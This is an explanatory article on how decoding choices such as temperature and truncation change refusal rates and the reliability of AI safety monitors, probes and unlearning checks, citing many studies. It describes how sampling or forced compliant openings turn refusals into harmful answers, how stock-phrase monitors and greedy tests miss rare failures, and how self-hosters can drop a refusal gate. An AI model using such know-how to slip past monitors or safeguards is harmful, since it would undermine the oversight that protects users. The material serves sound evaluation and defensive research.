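# How sampling and decoding choices change the reliability of model monitoring

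## From model probabilities to text, and what monitors read

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks one piece, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends. The rule may always take the most probable piece, draw at random, or generate several answers and keep one, so the same model can give quite different answers to the same question. The decoding settings are the full rule for turning the model's probabilities into the returned answer: how random the draw is, which pieces are excluded, whether the procedure searches ahead, how many answers it generates, and how it selects among them.

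Safety work depends on monitors, which are automatic checks of what models do. One monitor might look for signs that a model is helping with a dangerous request, another for signs that an answer is probably wrong. Developers and outside evaluators also test models before release, for instance by counting how often the models refuse harmful requests. Much of what monitors and evaluators examine is text that depends partly on the decoding settings.

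### Tokens, logits and the probability of an answer

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. To score the next token, the model first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. It then multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix, a step that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as a linear readout, and obtains one score for each token in the vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

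p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

An answer is a chain of such steps, each of which takes the earlier tokens as given. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only 0.37. Researchers therefore mostly work with log-probabilities, which are added rather than multiplied. Many uncertainty scores are computed from these log-probabilities and are meant to be high when an answer is likely to be wrong.

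Early tokens also have a large influence because every later distribution depends on them. If a reply opens with an apology, the model will usually go on to refuse.

### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It involves no chance, so in principle the same prompt gives the same answer every time. The main alternative is to draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability, and temperature controls how random that draw is. The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax:

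p_T(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, sampling uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. Lower values sharpen the distribution and higher values flatten it. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a method for computing bounds on the probability of model behaviour, notes that sampling becomes greedy decoding as T approaches zero, and that every token becomes equally likely as T grows without bound. This is why practitioners call greedy decoding "temperature zero", although the formula would divide by zero at T = 0. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, switches to greedy decoding for any temperature below 0.00001.

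Suppose a user has asked for something harmful and the model is about to write the first token of its reply. Only three tokens are possible: one that begins a refusal (logit 3), one that begins a compliant answer (logit 1), and one that begins some other reply (logit 0).

| Setting | Refusal opening | Compliant opening | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | always | never | never |
| T = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
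| T = 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The logits are the same in every row, but temperature changes the odds between tokens, which equal exp((z_i − z_j) / T). The refusal leads the compliant opening by two logits, so it is about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5, seven times as likely at T = 1 and less than three times as likely at T = 2. Out of a thousand such requests, sampling would open with compliance about 18 times at T = 0.5 and 231 times at T = 2. Greedy decoding would never do so, because it always picks the highest-ranked token and temperature doesn't change the ranking.

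The example is simplified. A real vocabulary has many tokens that can begin a refusal, and a reply that begins with one of them can still go on to help.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the softmax at temperature T is the distribution that maximises the expected logit plus T times the entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. When T is zero, the entropy term vanishes and all the probability goes to the top token. Raising T gives entropy more weight, which spreads probability across more tokens regardless of what they mean, so refusals are affected like any other text.

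### Cutting off the tail

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that plain sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, produced text that drifted into incoherence. They blamed the tail of the distribution, which consists of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to derail a passage. Truncation sampling removes the tail, rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities so that they sum to one, and samples from those tokens. Three versions are common.

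- **Top-k** keeps the k most probable tokens.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- **Min-p** keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because no single k suits every step. Hundreds of continuations may be reasonable at one step and only one at another, so top-p adjusts the number of candidates to the shape of the distribution. This works less well at high temperatures, because the distribution is flatter and it takes many more tokens to reach the same total probability. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p for this case. In one of its examples, a sentence about rainbows, the obvious next word is "light", which has a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3.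 At the higher temperature, top-p raises that only to 38.2%, whereas min-p leaves just two candidates, "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%.

In the three-token example at T = 1, top-k with k = 2 removes the "other" opening and rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises the refusal from 0.84 to 0.88 and the compliant opening from 0.114 to 0.119. Top-p with p = 0.9 gives the same result. With p = 0.8, the refusal token alone meets the threshold, so the compliant opening becomes impossible at this step even though the rule still nominally samples. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 0.084, which keeps the compliant opening and removes the "other" opening.

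Even a complete list of settings can leave the sampling rule ambiguous, because the order in which they are applied matters. vLLM applies the temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. Ji and colleagues define top-p as choosing the set from the model's original probabilities, then applying the temperature within it. With T = 2 and p = 0.9, vLLM's temperature step flattens the probabilities so that the refusal and compliant openings add up to only 0.86. All three tokens therefore stay, and the refusal has probability 0.63. In the order of Ji and colleagues, the third token is removed before the temperature is applied, and the refusal has probability 0.73. Two laboratories could therefore report identical settings and differ by ten percentage points in the refusal's probability.

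### Search, drafting and selection

Three further techniques change how the program assembles an answer. Beam search extends several partial answers at each step instead of one, and keeps the several most probable results. It is deterministic, like greedy decoding. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned it.

Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large target model then checks. Its standard acceptance rule is designed to leave the target model's output distribution unchanged.

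Best-of-n draws n complete answers and returns the one that a scoring function ranks highest, so the answer the user sees is not a typical draw.

### What monitors read, and when it exists

Monitors fall into four kinds by what they read. For decoding, the most important difference between them is when their input is produced, because an input that exists before the first token is sampled cannot depend on which token is chosen.

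The probabilities for the first token of a reply are available as soon as the model has processed the prompt. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) used them to predict the type of reply. They recorded first-token log-probabilities for about 3,000 chats in four classes (refusals, greetings, replies to thanks, and ordinary answers) and classified each chat by its three nearest neighbours. Accuracy was above 99% on three small open-weight models. It was about 97% on GPT-4o and 98% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose providers reveal only the 20 most probable tokens. However, the labels came from the type of prompt rather than the model's full reply, so a harmful prompt counted as a refusal even if the model complied. The result therefore shows that first-token probabilities separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not that they can identify when sampling turns a likely refusal into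 compliance.

Probabilities for later tokens depend on the tokens already in the reply. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, distinguish uncertainty scores that need a single pass through the model from scores that compare several generated answers. The comparison is based on the idea that a model that keeps changing its answer is probably unsure. These scores can be computed only after the answers have been generated, and how much the answers vary depends on the decoding settings.

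By default, vLLM reports log-probabilities from the original logits, before applying temperature, whereas its previous version reported them after. For the refusal token in the example, the current default gives −0.17 at any temperature, while the older convention would give −0.46 at T = 2. An uncertainty threshold tuned on one convention would give wrong results on the other, even if the model had not changed.

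Most refusal counts and many safety filters use the **final reply**, which is available only after all tokens have been drawn and any selection among candidates is complete. Some filters start earlier. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that score the partial reply at each new token and can stop it midway. In both cases, the filter's input is limited to the reply being produced and includes no information about other replies the decoding rule could have produced.

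Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they reply. A monitor can read this text before the final reply, but it too consists of sampled tokens, often thousands of them. The monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) is an off-the-shelf language model prompted to look for six categories of reasoning error. It runs once per reasoning step, in parallel with the monitored model, so it can raise an alarm before the answer appears. Reasoning also places the reply's first token much later in the output. To apply their first-token method to reasoning models, Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty block of reasoning and read the probabilities after it, so their results for these models cover only replies without prior reasoning.

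**Internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text, including the hidden state that produces the logits. A monitor that reads activations is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on them. The network computes the activations at the last prompt token before any sampling. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a linear probe on the hidden state at that token in a four-billion-parameter model, to predict whether the program the model was about to write would pass its tests. On 444 programming tasks, the probe reached an AUC of 0.881. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length.

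A probe can also read activations after generation has begun, in which case its input depends on the tokens sampled so far. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Among 412 attempts that had not yet stated an answer, it predicted with an AUC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be correct. Only 45 of those answers were wrong, so this estimate is rough.

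The activations on the prompt and the model's unadjusted probabilities for the first token are both available to a monitor before any token is drawn. No decoding setting, including temperature, changes either one. If the model refuses in one sample and complies in the next, the prompt activations are the same in both, so a probe that reads only those activations can't tell the samples apart. At best, the probe can estimate the model's tendency to refuse or comply, and how often the model does each still depends on the decoding settings. In the three-token example, the same probe reading precedes a compliant opening 2% of the time at T = 0.5 and 23% of the time at T = 2.

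### Testing under one rule and deploying under another

A safety evaluation therefore measures a model together with its decoding settings. *BEAVER* states that its probability bounds apply to the distribution that the decoding strategy creates. Refusal tests tend to be less explicit about decoding. Howard and colleagues note that the well-known benchmarks JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak measure how models respond to harmful and harmless prompts but prescribe no decoding procedure that would keep refusals stable as the temperature changes.

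Evaluators cannot always choose the sampling settings. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, which documents an Anthropic model launched in June 2026, the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be at least 0.99 if set, and top-k is unavailable. These limits rule out greedy decoding. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7 and ignores them. An old test script that requests temperature zero will therefore still run, but its author may wrongly record the results as greedy. By contrast, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it at any temperature, including ones that nobody has tested.

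So the question is when a result under one set of decoding settings still holds under another, and for which kinds of monitor. Even in the three-token example, an evaluator who decodes greedily would see the model open with a refusal on every run, while the same model deployed at T = 1 would open with compliance on about one such request in nine.

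## Temperature and the chance of a refusal

The one-in-nine figure expresses refusal as a probability, which is the right description for any model that samples. For a fixed prompt and fixed decoding settings, the model has some chance q of refusing. Greedy decoding forces q to 0 or 1, apart from small numerical effects, while sampling allows any value in between. In 2023 Huang and colleagues showed that changing the decoding settings alone could substantially weaken the safety training of open-weight models. Later findings on how much temperature matters appear to conflict, largely because researchers counted different things.

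### Three ways to count refusals

**Average harmful compliance** is the share of replies to harmful prompts that give the user what they asked for. Researchers who study attacks call it the attack success rate. The **flip rate** is the share of prompts whose label changes between repeated runs. The labels are usually refuse, partly comply and comply. **Greedy-refusal preservation** is how often the model's sampled replies are still refusals on prompts it refuses under greedy decoding.

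Suppose a model greedily refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and complies with the other 10. At a higher temperature, each of the 90 has a 2% chance of compliance and each of the 10 has an 18% chance of refusal. The expected number of compliant replies is 90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.82 = 10, the same as before, and preservation is 98%. With two labels, however, the chance that k runs of a prompt disagree is

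1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

which works out to a flip rate of about 15% over five runs and 25% over ten. So one change in temperature could appear in one paper as no effect, in another as a 2% loss and in a third as instability on a quarter of prompts. Flip rates also rise with the number of runs, so they are comparable only between studies that repeat each prompt equally often.

Preservation has a different bias. It can only fall from 100%, because it leaves out every prompt that the model answered under greedy decoding but might refuse when sampled. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, a 2026 paper on compressing the intermediate results that a model stores while it writes, reports the complement of preservation, which is the share of earlier refusals that turn into compliance. The paper uses this measure because prompts the model never refused can't dilute it. That makes it a good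 measure of how many refusals a change removes, but not of how much harmful text the model now produces overall.

### Why the opening tokens matter so much

The most direct evidence comes from forcing a model's first words. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave three small open-weight models 562 harmful requests and forced each reply to start with the first tokens of a compliant reply from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. Greedy decoding then continued the reply. Llama-3.2-3B produced harmful content for 6.4% of requests with no forced tokens, 29.0% with two and 30.6% with eight, so nearly all of the effect came from the first two. The corresponding rates for Qwen2.5-3B were 1.6%, 10.9% and 18.0%. These rates come from a judge model, which missed a good deal of the harm that Kaya found when labelling replies by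 hand. Even so, most replies did not go on to give harmful content, so a compliant opening makes a refusal much less likely but does not rule it out.

Refusals also tend to begin alike. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of 100 harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". Across seven models, only 31 of 8,512 greedy refusals opened as if to comply and declined later. Temperature affects the sampling of every token, but it is most likely to disrupt a refusal in the first few.

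At high temperatures, the wording of a refusal changes well before the decision to refuse does. Howard and colleagues classified ten samples for each of 1,019 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused under greedy decoding. Between T = 1 and T = 2, the share of samples that refused with a stock opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, while the share that were coherent and did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Refusals in less common wording, such as "I would advise against", made up most of the difference. A monitor that counts refusals by matching stock phrases would therefore have registered a drop of 25 percentage points, even though coherent replies that did not refuse rose by only about two points.

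### Repeated runs at ordinary temperatures

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, with no jailbreak text added. Each model answered every prompt at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature and no truncation, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the flip rate, which is the percentage of prompts whose label changed among the five runs at a given temperature.

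| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| T = 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

A good part of the increase has already happened by T = 0.3, which many users would consider nearly deterministic. For Qwen 3 8B, there is almost no further increase at higher temperatures.

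Average compliance did not follow the flip rate and was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen speculates that sampling at higher temperatures may produce less coherent replies that fail to engage with the request. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 and found higher average harmfulness at T = 0.7 in every Llama-based model it tested, but no discernible effect in Mistral-based models.

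**Flips at temperature zero.** Temperature zero involves no random draw, so the first row of the table ought to be all zeros. One cause of the flips is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the numbers slightly changes the total, and on a busy server that order depends on which other requests share the batch. When the two most likely tokens are almost tied, rounding can swap them, and the rest of the reply then differs. In Larsen's greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the same mechanism. Between 12% and 58% of its greedy replies were identical from run to run, and the refusal verdict flipped in 1.0–4.3% of cases. Those flips nearly cancelled out, so the averages hardly changed.

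Kaya used greedy decoding to regenerate 100 replies from each of two models on a single laptop and got the same tokens every time, so the variation isn't inherent to greedy decoding.

The judge can also cause flips. Larsen looked at prompts for which all five greedy replies were identical, so any difference in label had to come from the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of the 81 flips recorded for Qwen 2.5 at T = 0 are therefore measurement errors. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were sampled too. The measured flip rate also depends on the choice of judge. Over all 20 runs, Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge and 32% with Llama 3.1 70B. When Larsen kept only replies that both judges labelled the same way, the flip rate for the two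 models that both had labelled fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Dropping disputed replies also removes some real borderline behaviour, so the difference is not an estimate of judge error.

Many of the flips are changes between refusing and partly complying. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts had at least one change of label across the 20 runs. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the figure falls to 11.4%. These prompts drew full compliance in some runs and partial compliance or refusal in others.

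Copyright requests account for a large share of the instability. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By that standard, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, against 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 about self-harm. Larsen assigned the categories afterwards by matching keywords. The percentages also imply more unstable prompts in three categories than any single model had in total, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values. Replies to requests for song lyrics probably vary because the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear. An overall flip rate that includes many such requests is therefore weaker evidence about weapons or malware requests than it appears.

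A single test run is also less informative at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, one greedy run matched the majority label of five greedy runs for 98.7% of prompts. At T = 1, one run matched the five-run majority for 90.3% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the reliability of the shorter tests, because the runs being checked are among the five that define the majority. A majority label can also hide the behaviour that matters most, because a prompt that the model complies with in two of five runs counts as refused.

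### Temperature together with quantization

Operators who raise the temperature often also compress the model through quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) asked whether each change worsens the other's effect on safety. They tested nine models from six families at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

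Their results show the same pattern as Larsen's, on a larger scale. Among the more vulnerable models, average attack success changed only modestly, but the flip rate reached 53.0% at T = 1. That is the highest value in the study and comes from a vulnerable model at the top of the temperature range, so it is not typical.

Reducing precision to 4 bits left attack success the same or lower in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safety behaviour and saw attack success rise from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal also computed an index of whether the two changes together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. It ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly below zero, so they found no systematic compounding.

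Other studies are less reassuring about quantization. According to Kaya's summary of *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points in some compressed models, but by no more than 3 in any model using one popular 4-bit format. In Kaya's own tests with greedy decoding, a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, and also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. By contrast, when forced to begin its response compliantly, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often than the original. "Usually neutral" therefore describes an average over models and doesn't show that any particular compressed model behaves like its original.

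Kaya also compared the effects of sampling and compression. With sampling at T = 0.7 and a compliant opening forced, two runs of the uncompressed Llama-3.2-3B received different labels on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the uncompressed model and a run of the 4-bit copy differed on 19.4%, so on this measure compression added almost nothing to the disagreement from sampling. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the forced opening puts many prompts close to the line between refusal and compliance.

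### How many greedy refusals survive sampling

Howard and colleagues measured preservation on seven open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters, using 2,650 prompts, about half harmful and half benign. They drew ten samples per prompt at each of three temperatures, cut replies off at 128 tokens, and labeled each reply by majority vote of three judge models. In a check on 50 replies, this label matched the majority label of three human annotators 45 times. In the other five cases, the judge models labeled the reply a refusal and the humans did not, so the true number of refusals may be slightly lower than reported.

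At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of greedy refusals remained refusals. The lowest rate was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on one set of prompts. Few people use T = 2, however. At T = 1, a common default, the average over the same models and prompt sets was 96.8% (reported in the appendix).

A loss of about 3% per sample adds up when users can ask again. For prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, the table gives the percentage with at least one coherent, non-refusing reply in ten samples. "Gated" refers to the paper's remedy, which the next part explains.

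| Model | Plain, T = 1 | Plain, T = 2 | Gated, T = 1 | Gated, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 25.1 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 20.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 28.4 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Some of these prompts are benign, and the model had refused them out of excessive caution, so a reply that does not refuse is not always a failure. When the greedy reply was harmless and not a refusal, only 0.7% to 1.4% of samples at T = 2 were harmful.

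The Llama row seems to conflict with Larsen. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B at T = 1, but Larsen found label changes on 23.6% of prompts over five runs, while Howard and colleagues found a non-refusal for only 3.2% of prompts over ten. Several differences would raise Larsen's figure. Larsen counted shifts between refusal and partial compliance, included prompts that the model doesn't refuse under greedy decoding, and used a prompt set with many copyright requests. Larsen also applied no truncation, whereas Howard and colleagues used p-less sampling, a truncation rule that sets its own cutoff at each step. They had first tried the model's standard setting, top-p at 0.9, and found that 70.5% of replies were degenerate text at T = 1.5 and nearly all were at T = 2. A result for Llama at T = 2 can therefore hardly be separated from the truncation rule that makes the text readable.

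Preservation also overstates the net loss of refusals, because sampling can produce new refusals on prompts that the model answers greedily. On the harmful prompts of XSTest, one of the three prompt sets, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% under greedy decoding and 85.1% when sampled at T = 2, even though it lost about one in twenty of its greedy refusals on the full set. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt set, however, the model refused fewer harmful prompts when sampled at T = 2 than under greedy decoding. The largest drop was for Qwen3.8-27B, from 88.3% to 78.7%, and part of that came from degenerate text, which the authors count as neither a refusal nor an answer.

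### Refusal-gated decoding

A greedy refusal is usually recognizable within a few tokens, so a program can check for one before it starts to sample. A simple version would generate the whole greedy reply, return it if it is a refusal, and otherwise discard it and sample. This takes nearly twice as long as sampling alone. Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding, which stops the check as early as it can.

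1. The model processes the prompt and keeps the intermediate results, so that it need not process the prompt again.
2. It writes up to three tokens greedily. After each one, the program compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. The text passes if it could still grow into one of them or already begins with one. "I" passes, for instance, because "I cannot" is on the list.
3. If the text fails the comparison, the program throws the greedy tokens away and samples a reply from the original prompt at the requested temperature.
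4. If all three tokens pass, greedy decoding carries on under the same check. A reply that reaches its end or the length limit while still matching goes to the user as it stands. One that stops matching is discarded, and the program samples instead.

The list combines stock phrases from an existing refusal detector, a few handwritten phrases, and between 2 and 20 openings learned for each model. At least 98% of the calibration replies that began with a learned opening had to be real refusals. The program discards the greedy tokens before it samples, so every prompt it releases gets a reply from the same distribution as plain sampling.

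At T = 2 the method raised average preservation from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2.2–4.3% to the median response time for prompts that the model doesn't refuse. At T = 1 the gain was smaller, from 96.8% to 98.6%. The benefit is clearer over repeated attempts. Because a gated prompt gets the same greedy refusal each time, the share of prompts with at least one non-refusal among ten samples fell by half or more in every model except Qwen2.5-7B at T = 1, where it fell by slightly less than half.

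Most of the remaining failures come from refusals whose wording isn't on the list. The program missed 2.5% of Llama's greedy refusals but 20.3% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, which often deflects ("I'm here to provide factual information") or objects to the request without a stock apology. These cases go to sampling, which may or may not produce a refusal. Howard and colleagues also describe a variant that uses the model's activations to skip much of the greedy check.

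The gate also preserves whatever the model does under greedy decoding, including its mistakes. If the model answers a harmful request greedily, the gate adds no protection, and if it refuses a benign request greedily, the gate makes it refuse every time. On the benign half of one prompt set, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of requests under plain sampling at T = 2 and 68.5% with the gate. The harmful prompts in the largest test set were plain requests without jailbreak text, and the models that can reason before replying were tested with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the check would have to wait for the reply itself. The gate is part of the serving software, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave it out.

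### Deploying at temperature zero

Larsen recommends lower temperatures for safety-critical uses and calls temperature zero the most stable setting, which the flip rates support. But a model can also fail consistently. If the logits of the refusal and the compliant opening in the three-token example were swapped, greedy decoding would always open with compliance, whereas sampling would open with a refusal 11% of the time at T = 1 and 23% at T = 2. Temperature zero raises the chance of refusal to one for prompts where a refusal is the most likely opening, and lowers it to zero for the rest.

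Current evidence suggests that more prompts fall above the line than below it. Greedy decoding refused more harmful prompts than sampling in 18 of the 21 comparisons, although the sampling was done at the extreme setting of T = 2. Even under greedy decoding, the seven models failed to refuse between 12% and 26% of the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, the largest of the three sets. Not all of those replies are dangerous, but anyone who sends the same prompt to the same deployment will get the same reply. Someone who finds a prompt that produces a dangerous reply can therefore share it and expect it to work.

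The same regularity helps evaluators. If they and the operator both use greedy decoding, a single run per prompt finds nearly all the failures on the prompts tested, and a refused user gains little by repeating the request word for word. Rephrasing it may still get the model to comply.

The stability also depends on the deployment staying the same. Kaya compared greedy replies from the original models with those from 8-bit copies, which assign almost the same probabilities to text. When replies were forced to start with a compliant opening, the label changed for 3.0–10.1% of prompts, in both directions, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not significantly change. An operator who switches to an 8-bit copy could therefore see the same refusal rate as in the safety test while different prompts fail, and with greedy decoding those prompts would fail every time.

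## Rare outputs: what one greedy answer hides and many samples reveal

Safety tests usually record only one or a few answers per prompt, so they can miss rare failures. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so repeating the test won't reveal harmful answers that appear only under sampling. Sampling can reveal them, but a test still draws far fewer answers than a deployed model gives. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a service that gives a million answers a day will produce about ten failures a day.

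### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that one sampled answer to a prompt has probability p of showing some behaviour. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of k independent samples does is (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a behaviour appears in 2% of answers (p = 0.02), the probability of seeing it at least once in 50 independent samples (k = 50) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 64%. Greedy decoding may never show it, because when a model refuses 98% of the time, choosing the most likely token at each step will usually produce a refusal. The samples are independent if the program makes a fresh random draw for each answer, but not if the service stores and reuses replies.

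An evaluator needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, where p is the probability that a given sample fails. That is about 150 samples for p = 0.02 and 30,000 for p = 0.0001. If 1,000 samples contain no failures, the evaluator can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so an average failure rate over many prompts can't be used as p. Suppose two models each have an average failure rate of 2% over the same 100 prompts. The first fails 2% of the time on every prompt, so 50 samples per prompt will reveal failures on about 64 prompts. The second always fails on two prompts and never on the rest, so the same sampling will reveal failures on only two. A greedy test would probably find no failures in the first model and two in the second, so it would make the first model look safer.

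### Ten thousand answers to the same question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a greedy test misses. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak text, and collected one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at T = 1 from each model for each question. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or more. The table gives the percentage of questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

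| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of questions rises from five to about 230.

The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated samples, like the model's. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of questions after 10,000 samples per question, even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues list judge error among their limitations. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of questions for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably can't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge's false-alarm rate differs greatly between the two models.

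The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. With few samples per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more than 1,000 it gave harmful answers to more questions than Qwen did.

### Forgotten facts that come back

Unlearning methods train a finished model further so that it stops reproducing chosen material, such as private facts, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge. Developers usually check the result with greedy decoding. Research on extracting training data had already given reason to doubt this check. *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that greedy decoding recovers more memorised passages than a single random sample does, but random sampling overtakes it after 3 to 81 samples per passage.

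Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, a paper they have since revised, turned repeated sampling into a measure of unlearning. They score each sampled answer from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the answer that the model should have forgotten. If S₁, …, S_k are the scores of k independent samples, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

The metric leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. When each answer scores either 0 or 1, leak@k for a single question equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one sampled answer scores 1.

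To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw n = 200 samples per question and average the highest score over every possible group of k. With an all-or-nothing score and c leaking samples, that average is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 4 of the 200 samples leak, the estimate for k = 50 is 69%. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the earlier formula gives 64%. That shortcut comes out too low on average, because the curve flattens as p grows: an overestimate of p raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The group average has no such bias. For graded scores, the estimator sorts them from lowest to highest as s₁ to sₙ, sets s₀ = 0, and computes

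Σ_j (s_j − s_{j−1}) · (1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k))

Each step up in score counts in proportion to the chance that a random group of k contains a score at least that high.

The benchmark TOFU consists of questions about 200 invented authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200 authors and then applied unlearning methods to remove 20 of them. They used a language model trained to detect whether one text implies another to check whether each answer conveyed the forgotten fact. The table gives leak@k at T = 1 without truncation, and the last column gives the average score on facts that the model should have retained. "Retrained" is a model trained without the 20 authors, and the rows below it are unlearning methods.

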